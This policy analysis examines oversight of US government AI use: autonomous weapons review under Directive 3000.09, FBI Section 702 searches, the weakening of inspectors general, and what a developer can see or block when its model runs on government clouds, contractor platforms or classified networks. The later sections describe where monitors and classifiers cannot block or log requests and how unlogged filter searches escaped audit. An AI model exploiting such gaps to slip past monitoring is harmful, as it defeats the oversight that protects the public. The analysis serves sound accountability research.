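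The drone then needs senior officials to review it, a step that DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme, describes as going beyond the ordinary testing of weapons. Under the 2023 text, three officials have to approve the drone before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The drone is reviewed again before the army fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

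The reviewers must be satisfied that the drone will stay within the area and time limits its commander has set, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it can't. They also assess how likely it is to fail, how serious a failure would be, and what the army will do about it. Before the army fields the drone, they need test results under realistic conditions, training for the operators and a completed legal review.

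Many weapons are exempt from senior review. If the company sells only a version in which an operator picks each tank, the drone is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review. Some weapons that defend a crewed base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision are also exempt, since a person could hardly approve each shot in time. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. The waiver can't cover the legal review.

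Outsiders can't tell how strict the senior reviewers are. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. That could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or that the department had granted waivers. After the directive was updated in 2023, the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

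The directive fits general-purpose models less well than it fits the drone. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Suppose Claude analyzes video from a hundred reconnaissance drones and gives an officer a ranked list of targets, and the officer chooses which to hit. The software is probably not a weapon system, and the missile is at most semi-autonomous, so neither needs senior review. This is true even if the officer has three hundred targets and ten seconds for each, which may leave little time for judgment.

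CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions, though he also thinks disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon is a serious problem.

The department may already have settled the question. NSPM-11 ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, which CSIS notes is the directive's first fixed schedule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No updated text seems to have become public by the start of December 2026, so the January 2023 version remains the best available guide. Yearly reviews should help the directive keep up with the technology, but they also give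 the department a yearly chance to relax it, unless Congress puts the standard of human judgment into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners aim for an initial capability by October 2027 and want Congress to give it powers similar to those of the army or navy, including over acquisition. The planners say that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate the powers he has. A command that bought its own weapons would presumably need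 lawyers to review them, whether its own or another service's.

### The legal review of new weapons

The department has required a legal review of every new weapon, autonomous or not, since 1974. Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon usually conduct the review. They check whether a treaty or other rule bans this type of weapon, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could aim it at a military target. If the weapon fails any of these tests, the service is not allowed to buy it.

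For the drone over the valley, the question about aim is the hardest. A lawyer can use an artillery shell's known range of error to work out the area where it will land. The drone's accuracy depends on what its software has learned to recognise as a tank, so she has to rely on tests. If it mistakes one school bus in fifty for a tank, she needs to know whether this happens only in fog or in all conditions. Her review covers only the drone's intended use. If a commander later sends it over a town, the commander has to decide at the time whether that attack is legal, perhaps with another lawyer's help.

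Some of these lawyers now have less time for reviews. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request to use such a weapon must send a signed explanation to a central task force. The department's release, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the deadline applies "generally" and that the memorandum doesn't authorise violations of law. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

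Ten days is probably enough to review a radio jammer that resembles five earlier ones. It may be too short for a weapon that depends on a trained model, because the lawyer would have little time to request more tests and might have to rely on the manufacturer's. The memorandum covers only counter-drone weapons, so it does not change the review of the tank-hunting drone.

### Intelligence about Americans

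An intelligence analyst with the Ohio file works mainly under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. The order assigns each intelligence agency its tasks and limits what the agency may do with information about US persons. An agency can collect, keep or share such information only under procedures, often called the Attorney General's guidelines, that its head has written and the attorney general has approved. Agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible when they collect inside the United States, and agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence there to learn about Americans' domestic activities.

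If the analyst works for one of the military's intelligence agencies, she must follow the procedures in a manual that the Defense Department issued in 2016. She first needs a proper purpose. Looking for people who have trained at a militia's camp abroad could qualify, but profiling everyone in Ohio to see who might vote against the president plainly would not.

She also has to show that the file falls into a category of information her agency may collect. One category is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase". A file that any advertiser could buy arguably qualifies, even though few people in Ohio would think of their movements as public. Because the file is large and sensitive, the head of the agency or a delegate also has to decide whether collecting it is reasonable and whether it needs extra safeguards.

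The rules on searching the data are a bigger obstacle. Analysts must tailor their queries, as far as practicable, to avoid returning irrelevant information about Americans. A request to profile everyone in the state does almost the opposite, and a conscientious lawyer should send it back.

Suppose the analyst instead asks the model to read all the records and return only the names of people who visited the camp. A reviewer sees six names in the answer, which seems well tailored. But to produce those names, the model may have worked out the habits and associates of millions of people. When the manual came out, an agency would have needed a very large staff to do that, so there was little reason to address whether analysis that no person reads counts as an intrusion. Much of the disagreement about AI and mass surveillance is over this question, which the manual doesn't settle.

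The FBI's domestic work falls under separate guidelines that the attorney general issued in 2008. They let agents open an "assessment" for an authorised purpose without specific facts pointing to a suspect, and consult commercial databases during it. In both systems, the attorney general approves the procedures, and the agency applies them to individual requests that the attorney general does not normally see.

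### Lawyers, inspectors general and the privacy board

The agency's lawyers are the only overseers likely to see the Ohio request before the analyst runs it, and only if someone asks them. Formally they only give advice, but a refusal is hard to ignore in practice because an official who goes ahead anyway can't later claim to have acted in good faith. An approval protects the official by supporting that claim, which gives people a reason to look for a lawyer who will say yes. If the general counsel says no, the agency's head can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding.

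Inspectors general mostly investigate after the fact. They can demand an agency's records, interview its staff and refer crimes to prosecutors, and Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to give them the information they need. They can recommend that the agency delete the Ohio profiles, but can't order it to. The secretary of war can also stop the department's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or operational plans if he judges this necessary for national security, but Congress must then receive an explanation.

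The president can dismiss most of the important inspectors general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. President Trump ignored this requirement when he dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025.

An inspector general also needs logs to see what the analyst asked the model. An instruction from the Pentagon's chief information officer, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires software teams to use only AI services that designated officials can audit and monitor, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. The teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction concerns software development, so it wouldn't cover the analyst.

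The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is outside the agencies but within the executive branch. Congress gave it five members, no more than three from one party, to review the government's counterterrorism work. It can read classified records and publish what it finds, but it can't halt a programme. It could examine the Ohio profiles if the agency made them to look for terrorists, but probably not if the agency was looking for foreign spies. The board needs three members to act, and the dismissals of January 2025 left it with one.

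### Formal powers

| Body | Who appoints and can dismiss its members | What it can see | What it can stop | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer | The agency's head does both | The agency's AI uses, assessments and waivers | High-impact uses that break the minimum practices, outside national security systems | The AI inventory (not at the Department of War or intelligence agencies) and summaries of waivers |
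| OMB | The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director at will | What agencies report, including waivers | Nothing directly under M-25-21, though it can rewrite the rules | Its memoranda and a combined inventory |
| Senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | The president appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them | Designs, test results and legal reviews of the weapons before them | Development or fielding of a weapon that needs review, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver | Nothing on particular weapons |
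| Military lawyers who review weapons | The services assign them; the president appoints their chiefs with the Senate's consent and can remove them | The weapon's design, intended use and test data | Purchase of a weapon they find illegal | Very little |
| Agency general counsels | The president, with the Senate's consent, at the Department of War and the CIA; senior officials at some other agencies. Whoever appoints them can generally dismiss them | Requests that staff bring to them | Nothing formally, though officials rarely ignore a refusal | Very little |
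| Attorney general | The president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at will | Draft procedures, and activities for which an agency needs individual approval | Procedures and activities that need the attorney general's approval | Many of the procedures, sometimes with deletions |
| Inspectors general | The president, with the Senate's consent, at the large departments, the CIA and the NSA; agency heads at some smaller agencies. Dismissal requires notice to Congress | Nearly all of the agency's records, but some agency heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Nothing; they recommend changes and refer crimes | Audits and twice-yearly reports, without classified material |
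| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president appoints members with the Senate's consent for six-year terms; the statute is silent on dismissal | Executive branch records on counterterrorism, including classified ones | Nothing; it advises and reports | Reports, as far as classification allows |

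## How well government self-supervision has worked

Little public evidence exists yet on how well agencies supervise their use of AI models, because most of that use is recent and the most sensitive part is classified. There is a much longer record for a similar activity, government staff searching data they already hold for information about particular Americans. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, cited this record in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they called the enforcement of existing surveillance law "weak and susceptible to abuse" and argued that Anthropic's limits were critical for that reason.

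### FBI searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a warrant for each person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target emails a cousin in Cleveland, the cousin's replies also go into a government database. FBI staff can then search it for the cousin by name, phone number or email address without a judge's permission.

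DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the rule that agents must still follow. The search must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim, and be reasonably likely to succeed based on specific facts. An agent could probably run the search after learning that a suspected Iranian spy had phoned the cousin twice, but could not run it only to vet the cousin before he repairs the office boiler.

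Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division regularly review the FBI's searches. They found few serious problems in the early years, but from about 2016 they saw a sharp rise in improper searches. Many staff had misunderstood the rule. The FBI's software also let them run a long list of names as one "batch job", so a single bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves the programme's procedures each year, held that the FBI's practice broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

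Violations continued after that ruling. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Locke Step, cites a count of more than 278,000 improper searches from an opinion that the court wrote in April 2022 and released a year later. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

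The donor search was a batch job that resembles the request for the Ohio profiles. The FBI analyst believed that a foreign government was trying to influence the campaign, which is a legitimate reason to investigate. But the National Security Division checked the list and found that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to satisfy the rule.

#### The reforms

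The FBI's first reforms mostly added paperwork. From 2019, its systems required staff to write down a reason for searching for an American, and in 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to set up an internal audit office. The division still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021.

Changing a default in the FBI's search software seems to have done more. FBI staff often search many databases at once, and until 2021 such a search included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so people could search it without meaning to. The FBI changed the default so that users had to opt in. It also began requiring advance approval for sensitive searches, and in 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rule through negligence.

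In April 2024, Congress put many of these measures into law, and added others, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. An FBI lawyer or supervisor must now approve every search for an American before it is run, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days. With limited exceptions, staff may no longer search the data solely to find evidence of a crime. The FBI at first let only its lawyers approve searches. It later considered letting supervisors approve them too, but told the inspector general that it had decided against this for now.

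| Year | Searches for Americans that the FBI reported | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | The FBI begins to reverse the default setting |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Staff have to opt in to search Section 702 data |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | The new law takes effect in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The Record, a news site, reports the 2021 figure, and the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the others. These figures count roughly how many people were searched for, which is lower than the number of searches. The 2021 total is also unusual, because the FBI ran about 1.9 million search terms that year to find possible victims of foreign hackers. Even so, the fall is too large for the counting method to explain.

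Compliance improved as well. The inspector general concluded that improper searches by the FBI no longer seemed widespread, and that most remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. He put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, meaning about one search in seventy was improper.

#### The searches nobody counted

The figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out one kind of search. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, written by advocates of reform, describes an FBI tool called the "advanced filter function". An agent who had called up a foreign target's messages could pick one of the target's contacts from a list and read only the messages with that person. The FBI considered this a way of sorting results, so it didn't log it as a search. Typing the contact's name into the search box would have required approval and a written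 reason, and an auditor would have reviewed the search later.

The National Security Division learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after the new law took effect. It spent several months working out whether using the filter counted as searching, and the tool stayed in use until early 2025. The division told the court that it had no historical data to check whether the searches were proper. So the compliance rate covers only the searches that the FBI recorded, and the number of unrecorded searches is unknown.

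The surveillance court ruled on the subject again on 17 March 2026, but the government has not released the ruling. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court found that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages amounts to a search for that person, and it ordered the government to rebuild the filters. It still approved the programme for another year. The Justice Department has reportedly appealed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critic's article, says the CIA and the National Security Agency used such filters too.

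The dispute over filters matters for AI. Suppose an analyst has properly retrieved the messages of fifty foreign targets and asks a model to summarise everything a woman in Toledo wrote to them. The analyst never searched the database for her name, so it would not appear in a log of database searches. If the press reports of the court's reasoning are right, the request is a search for the woman and needs the same approval as any other search. An agency would then have to log and review its staff's requests to the model as well as their database searches.

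#### What internal reviewers achieved

Officials inside the executive branch found most of the faults described so far. The National Security Division noticed the rise in improper searches, the donor list and the filter tool, and reported them to the court. Its lawyers could read the classified searches and the reasons agents gave for them. No developer has comparable access. The inspector general's report says that oversight brought past problems to light and led to the reforms.

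But the reviewers worked slowly. They noticed the rise around 2016, and the FBI did not make the changes that reduced the numbers until 2021 and 2022. Those changes did not help Americans whose messages agents had improperly read earlier, in 2017 for example.

The FBI also had a strong reason to respond when the division reported violations, because it could not keep using Section 702 data without a court's yearly approval. The court has never shut the programme down over improper searches, but it has repeatedly demanded changes. No court approves an agency's procedures for data it has bought from a broker, so reviewers who found improper searches of the Ohio file would have to persuade the agency's own leadership to act. Self-supervision has therefore probably worked better under Section 702 than it will for most government uses of AI.

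Close supervision may also have discouraged legitimate searches. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they worried that agents had become reluctant to run searches they ought to run, and might miss a serious threat as a result. Some of them blamed "audit fatigue". The inspector general did not investigate why searches had fallen, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to better discipline and how much to excessive caution.

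The strictest of these controls also apply only to the FBI. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the government ran more than 13,000 known searches for Americans in 2024. The FBI reported 5,518 of these, so other agencies, which do not need an FBI lawyer's approval, ran more than half.

### The renewal fight of 2026

Congress had to renew Section 702 in April 2026, and members disagreed about whether internal supervision was enough or a judge should approve searches for Americans. A proposal to require a judge's approval had fallen one vote short in the House in 2024.

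Supporters of the existing system argue that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, so it shouldn't need permission to look at them again. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who told Congress that it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant to look at the messages when terrorism or espionage is at stake. Intelligence officials say a warrant requirement would make the programme less effective.

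Opponents reply that approval by a colleague is no substitute for approval by a judge. They also say that the government's own figures undermine its old argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Only 28 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans in 2025 returned anything, and most proposals would let agents check whether the database contains a person's messages before applying for a warrant. At the 2025 rate, agents would file about 2,100 applications a year. That is still a lot of work for a small court, but far less than the 200,000 or so searches the government used to cite. A warrant requirement might even reduce audit fatigue, since an agent with too weak an application would have it refused rather than risk a disciplinary case after the search.

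Neither side prevailed in April, when Republican defections sank five-year and eighteen-month extensions of Section 702 and Congress passed two short ones instead. Between the two, on 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that relied on more internal supervision. The bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review all searches monthly, and it would have made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. It did not require a warrant. House Republicans had also attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

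By then the dispute was also about who would run the programme. President Trump had announced that Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, would become acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that he would use the data against the president's opponents. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that Congress had been close to a three-year extension before the announcement. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day. The written safeguards were the same as in May, so the members who changed their minds were evidently judging the people who would apply them.

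Collection has continued despite the lapse because the law lets a yearly approval run its full term. The surveillance court had granted one in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected. He still wanted an early renewal because he feared that companies might begin refusing to cooperate.

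Congress has debated all this while the court's ruling on the filters has remained unpublished. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for its release, as part of the deal described in Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), and they asked for publication by 15 May. The law required the government to release the ruling, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. In late October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that it had still done neither. An official fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling claimed 98.9 per cent compliance, and the reporters who examined it found no mention of the ruling.

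In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law before the end of the year. Some senators wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring a warrant. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. President Trump has said he opposes renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill.

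### Phone records, wiretap applications and facial recognition

Internal reviewers have generally been better at finding breaches of a rule than at questioning whether the rule is lawful. The clearest example is the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which ended after Edward Snowden's leaks. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the National Security Agency had been comparing each day's new records with a watch list of about 17,800 phone numbers. Fewer than 2,000 of them met the surveillance court's standard. The agency had been doing this since 2006 while telling the court otherwise. The department reported the violation, and the court restricted the programme until the agency fixed the problem.

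But internal supervision did not resolve the larger problem of whether the programme itself was legal. Government lawyers had concluded that it was, and the surveillance court agreed more than thirty times. An auditor who accepted that conclusion had no reason to object to a properly run search. In January 2014, seven months after the leak, a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Similarly, if an agency's lawyers had already approved the profiles, its auditors would have little reason to object to the Ohio file.

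In 2020, the Justice Department's inspector general audited FBI applications to wiretap individual Americans. The FBI needs a court order for these wiretaps and must keep a file of documents that support each factual statement in the application. The inspector general selected 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or statements that the file did not adequately support, an average of about twenty per application.

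The FBI's own lawyers and the National Security Division had already seen signs of this in earlier reviews, where they found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. The FBI had not used those results to look for a general cause. It had also told field offices in advance which applications would be reviewed, so agents had time to find missing documents. The inspector learned more by choosing his own sample and not telling the offices in advance which applications he would examine.

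The department eventually reported to the court 209 errors in the 29 applications. Many were small, such as a wrong date, and the department judged four to be material. But the judges had approved all 29 applications without knowing about the errors, because a judge who hears only from the government depends on the accuracy of its paperwork. This weakens the case for relying on warrants alone. Locke Step draws the opposite lesson from a related scandal, the FBI's flawed wiretap applications against Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. An inspector general could count the errors in those applications because agents had sworn to a written account of the facts, whereas a search of the Section 702 database leaves much less to check.

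The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a more basic failure in 2021 when it asked federal agencies with police powers about facial recognition. Their staff often used the technology through state governments or private companies. Thirteen of the fourteen agencies that reported using such outside systems did not track which ones their employees used. One agency first told GAO that its staff used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

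Employees at that agency had found a useful service online and started using it, and their managers had never asked about it. Nobody seems to have been hiding anything. A general-purpose AI model is even easier to adopt this way, since an employee needs only a browser. In a second report, in 2023, GAO found that seven agencies had begun using facial recognition services without requiring any training, and that staff had run about 60,000 searches while no training was required.

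#### Audits of AI use

The public inventories of AI have had similar gaps. The GAO audit that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite, from December 2023, found that fifteen of twenty agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. Some of the errors were mundane, such as listing a use that wasn't AI. The inventories may have become more accurate since 2023, but agencies now have far more to list. In July 2025 GAO reported that eleven agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 for 2023. Officials told GAO that they had trouble keeping their policies on acceptable use up to date as the technology changed.

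There is less public evidence about military AI. The reported findings of GAO's 2026 review of the department's "responsible AI" tenets cover its preparations for supervising AI, not how often analysts have used a model improperly or whether reviewers would have noticed.

### The independence of reviewers since January 2025

The National Security Division was never independent of the president, who appoints its head. It could still be effective, partly because inspectors general, the oversight board and the surveillance court could question its work. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has weakened several bodies that question such work or advise officials before they act.

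**Inspectors general.** In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a group of inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the president had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice and reasons. But she declined to reinstate them, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. If other judges follow her reasoning, the notice requirement gives inspectors general little protection against a president who ignores it.

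The offices kept working after the dismissals. In December 2025 the defence inspector general's office reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending sensitive details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. The Justice Department's inspector general was not dismissed, and his office completed its critical review of the FBI's searches in October 2025. An office can evidently still criticise a cabinet secretary without its confirmed head, but it is harder to know which investigations an acting head decided not to open.

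The dismissal of three members, all Democrats, left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without a quorum. Two of them sued and won in district court in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

All three members dismissed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had voted in 2023 to recommend requiring court approval for searches for Americans in Section 702 data. Beth Williams, the one member who remained, had opposed the recommendation. PCLOB's 2026 report on the programme described the safeguards as robust and said that the 2024 reforms had improved privacy so far, though it was too early to evaluate them fully. The inspector general's findings support much of this assessment. But because the dismissals had removed everyone on the board who favoured court approval, the board's agreement with the government is weaker evidence that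 the safeguards work.

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. He said he didn't want lawyers who would act as roadblocks to the president's orders. A secretary is entitled to advisers he trusts, and the removed lawyers' successors may be just as careful. The removals probably affect junior lawyers more. A major who thinks a tank-hunting drone needs another month of tests now has more reason to wonder whether her superiors will see her as obstructive if she says so.

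**Testing and civilian harm.** In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees realistic testing of major weapons from 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. The officials who review autonomous weapons need evidence from such tests. The department also moved to close offices that help commanders avoid and investigate civilian deaths, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required by law.

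Department of Homeland Security agents use facial recognition and commercial location data. In March 2025 the department dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office, saying that this office and two others had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would keep doing the work the law requires with fewer people. The smaller office may be able to answer complaints, but it will struggle to examine new AI systems before agents start using them.

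The FBI's internal audit office has lost some of its standing too. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, it has never had enough staff, and has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its employees learned that the office would become part of the FBI's Inspection Division and that the job of leading it would be eliminated. The head resigned in April. The FBI was still waiting for the Justice Department to approve the reorganisation when the inspector general published his report in October.

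The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has since told Congress that a "continuous double audit" covers all of the FBI's Section 702 searches. The inspector general's report describes a similar arrangement, in which the audit office and the National Security Division both review every search for an American. The inspector general thought some of this work was unnecessarily duplicated, but wanted the division to keep reviewing all of the searches because the FBI's auditors lacked staff and expertise. Both sets of auditors check the searches that the FBI has logged, so a second audit would not have caught the filter tool unless one set had also looked for searches missing from the log.

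## What a developer can see and block

The Justice Department's lawyers missed the FBI's filter tool because it left no record, but they could read the records that existed, while a developer often can't read any. If an agency runs the model on its own systems, the prompts stay there, and the developer may not know that a particular analyst or project exists.

How much a developer can see and block depends mainly on whose computers run the model. The analyst could send the Ohio file to the same model through the developer's public service, a government cloud, a classified network or a contractor's software, and different people could read her request in each case.

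### Where the model runs

When the analyst uses the developer's own public service, her prompts go to servers the developer controls, under a contract between the company and her or her agency. A safety classifier scores each request as it arrives and can block the answer. The company usually keeps prompts and answers for some weeks, or longer if a classifier has flagged them, so its staff can check what else the account has been used for. They can suspend the account the same day or change the model for everyone. Some large customers negotiate terms under which the company stores no prompts. Classifiers may still run for these customers, but staff have few records to review.

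A government cloud is a group of data centres that meets federal security standards, usually run by a company such as Amazon or Microsoft. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Department of War authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in such clouds, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency often contracts with the cloud company or a reseller, which has a separate agreement with the developer. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon has traditionally copied each supplier's model into accounts that the supplier can't enter, so the supplier doesn't get the prompts or logs, though the agency can keep its own log. The developer could end its deal with Amazon, but this would affect every customer, and it can't cut off an individual analyst because it doesn't know she is using the model. Even the cloud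 company may know little about what its customer is doing, as Microsoft found with the Israeli military.

A classified network has no connection to the public internet. Somebody has to bring the finished model in, and no information comes out unless the agency allows it.

Many analysts reach a model through a contractor's platform. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic partnered in late 2024 with Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and spy agencies, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's cloud. An analyst using this kind of platform may never write a prompt. She opens the Ohio file and clicks a button, and the software writes the prompts, sends the model a few records at a time and assembles the answers. The contractor and the agency can log the whole job, but the model receives only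 pieces of it.

The usage policy also applies to the analyst indirectly on such a platform. For the department's work, it was the platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's policy. If the analyst broke it, Anthropic's complaint would presumably be against its partner, which might know no more about the Ohio profiles than Anthropic did.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that this makes open models attractive to governments, because a government that holds the weights doesn't depend on a supplier's policy and can't have the model taken away. A licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer has to hear about a breach from someone else. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama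 model, although Meta's terms barred military use. The researchers had described the tool in published papers. An agency profiling Ohio in secret would not do that, so the developer might never hear of it.

The table compares these arrangements. The row for Claude Gov relies on facts that nobody disputed in court, and the row for OpenAI relies on the company's own account.

| Where the model runs | Who contracts with whom | Who holds the logs | Whether the developer's classifiers run | Whether the developer can change or withdraw the model |
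|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's public service | The user or agency with the developer | The developer, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise | Yes, and they can block | Yes, immediately |
| Government cloud run by another company | The agency with the cloud company or a reseller, which has its own agreement with the developer | The agency, and sometimes the cloud company | Often not, though the cloud company may run its own filters | Only by withholding new versions or ending its deal with the cloud company |
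| Classified network, Claude Gov | The department or its main contractor with Anthropic or a partner | Not publicly known, but Anthropic can't read the prompts | A monitor scores prompts but can't block, and Anthropic can't read the scores | No, but it can decline to supply the next model |
| Classified cloud, OpenAI | The department with OpenAI | Not publicly known | Yes; OpenAI runs and updates them | OpenAI says it controls the safety layer and could terminate the contract |
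| Contractor's platform, such as Palantir's | The agency with the contractor, and the contractor with the developer | Usually the contractor and the agency | Depends on where the platform runs the model | Usually only through the contractor |
| Released weights | Nobody, apart from a public licence | Whoever runs the model | Only if the user installs them | No |

The rows overlap in practice. The department used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, so a single request could pass through a contractor's software before reaching a model on a classified network.

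### Claude Gov on the department's systems

Anthropic's lawsuit produced the most detailed public account of how a developer's model runs inside the department. The district court described commercial Claude as relying on training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy, with much more limited real-time safeguards in Claude Gov. If the analyst asked for the Ohio profiles, Claude Gov's monitor might give the prompt a very high risk score, and the model could still write the profiles. Anthropic would see neither the score nor the prompt. The department or one of its contractors presumably can see them, but nothing public shows who holds the scores or whether anybody looks at them.

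That leaves the usage policy, which is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's engineers can't log in to check whether the department follows it. In its appeal brief, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that only the department could give Anthropic's security-cleared engineers access to a deployed model, and that they would then work under the department's oversight.

Anthropic also can't change a Claude model after delivering it. It has to train a replacement, and the department decides whether to install it. Before installation, the department and outside cloud companies test the new model with prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. If Anthropic heard that the analyst had profiled Ohio, it could train its next model to refuse such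 requests, but she could keep using the old one until the department replaced it.

These facts come from sworn declarations by Anthropic executives, who had a reason to play down the company's access because the department had accused Anthropic of having too much of it. But the department runs the systems and had a strong reason to prove the executives wrong, and it offered no evidence that they were. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government also dropped its claim in the appeals court that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Outsiders will rarely get better evidence about a classified system. The evidence that Anthropic had little access helped it answer the charge of sabotage, but it also means that for a year the company's limits on surveillance depended on the department's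 good faith.

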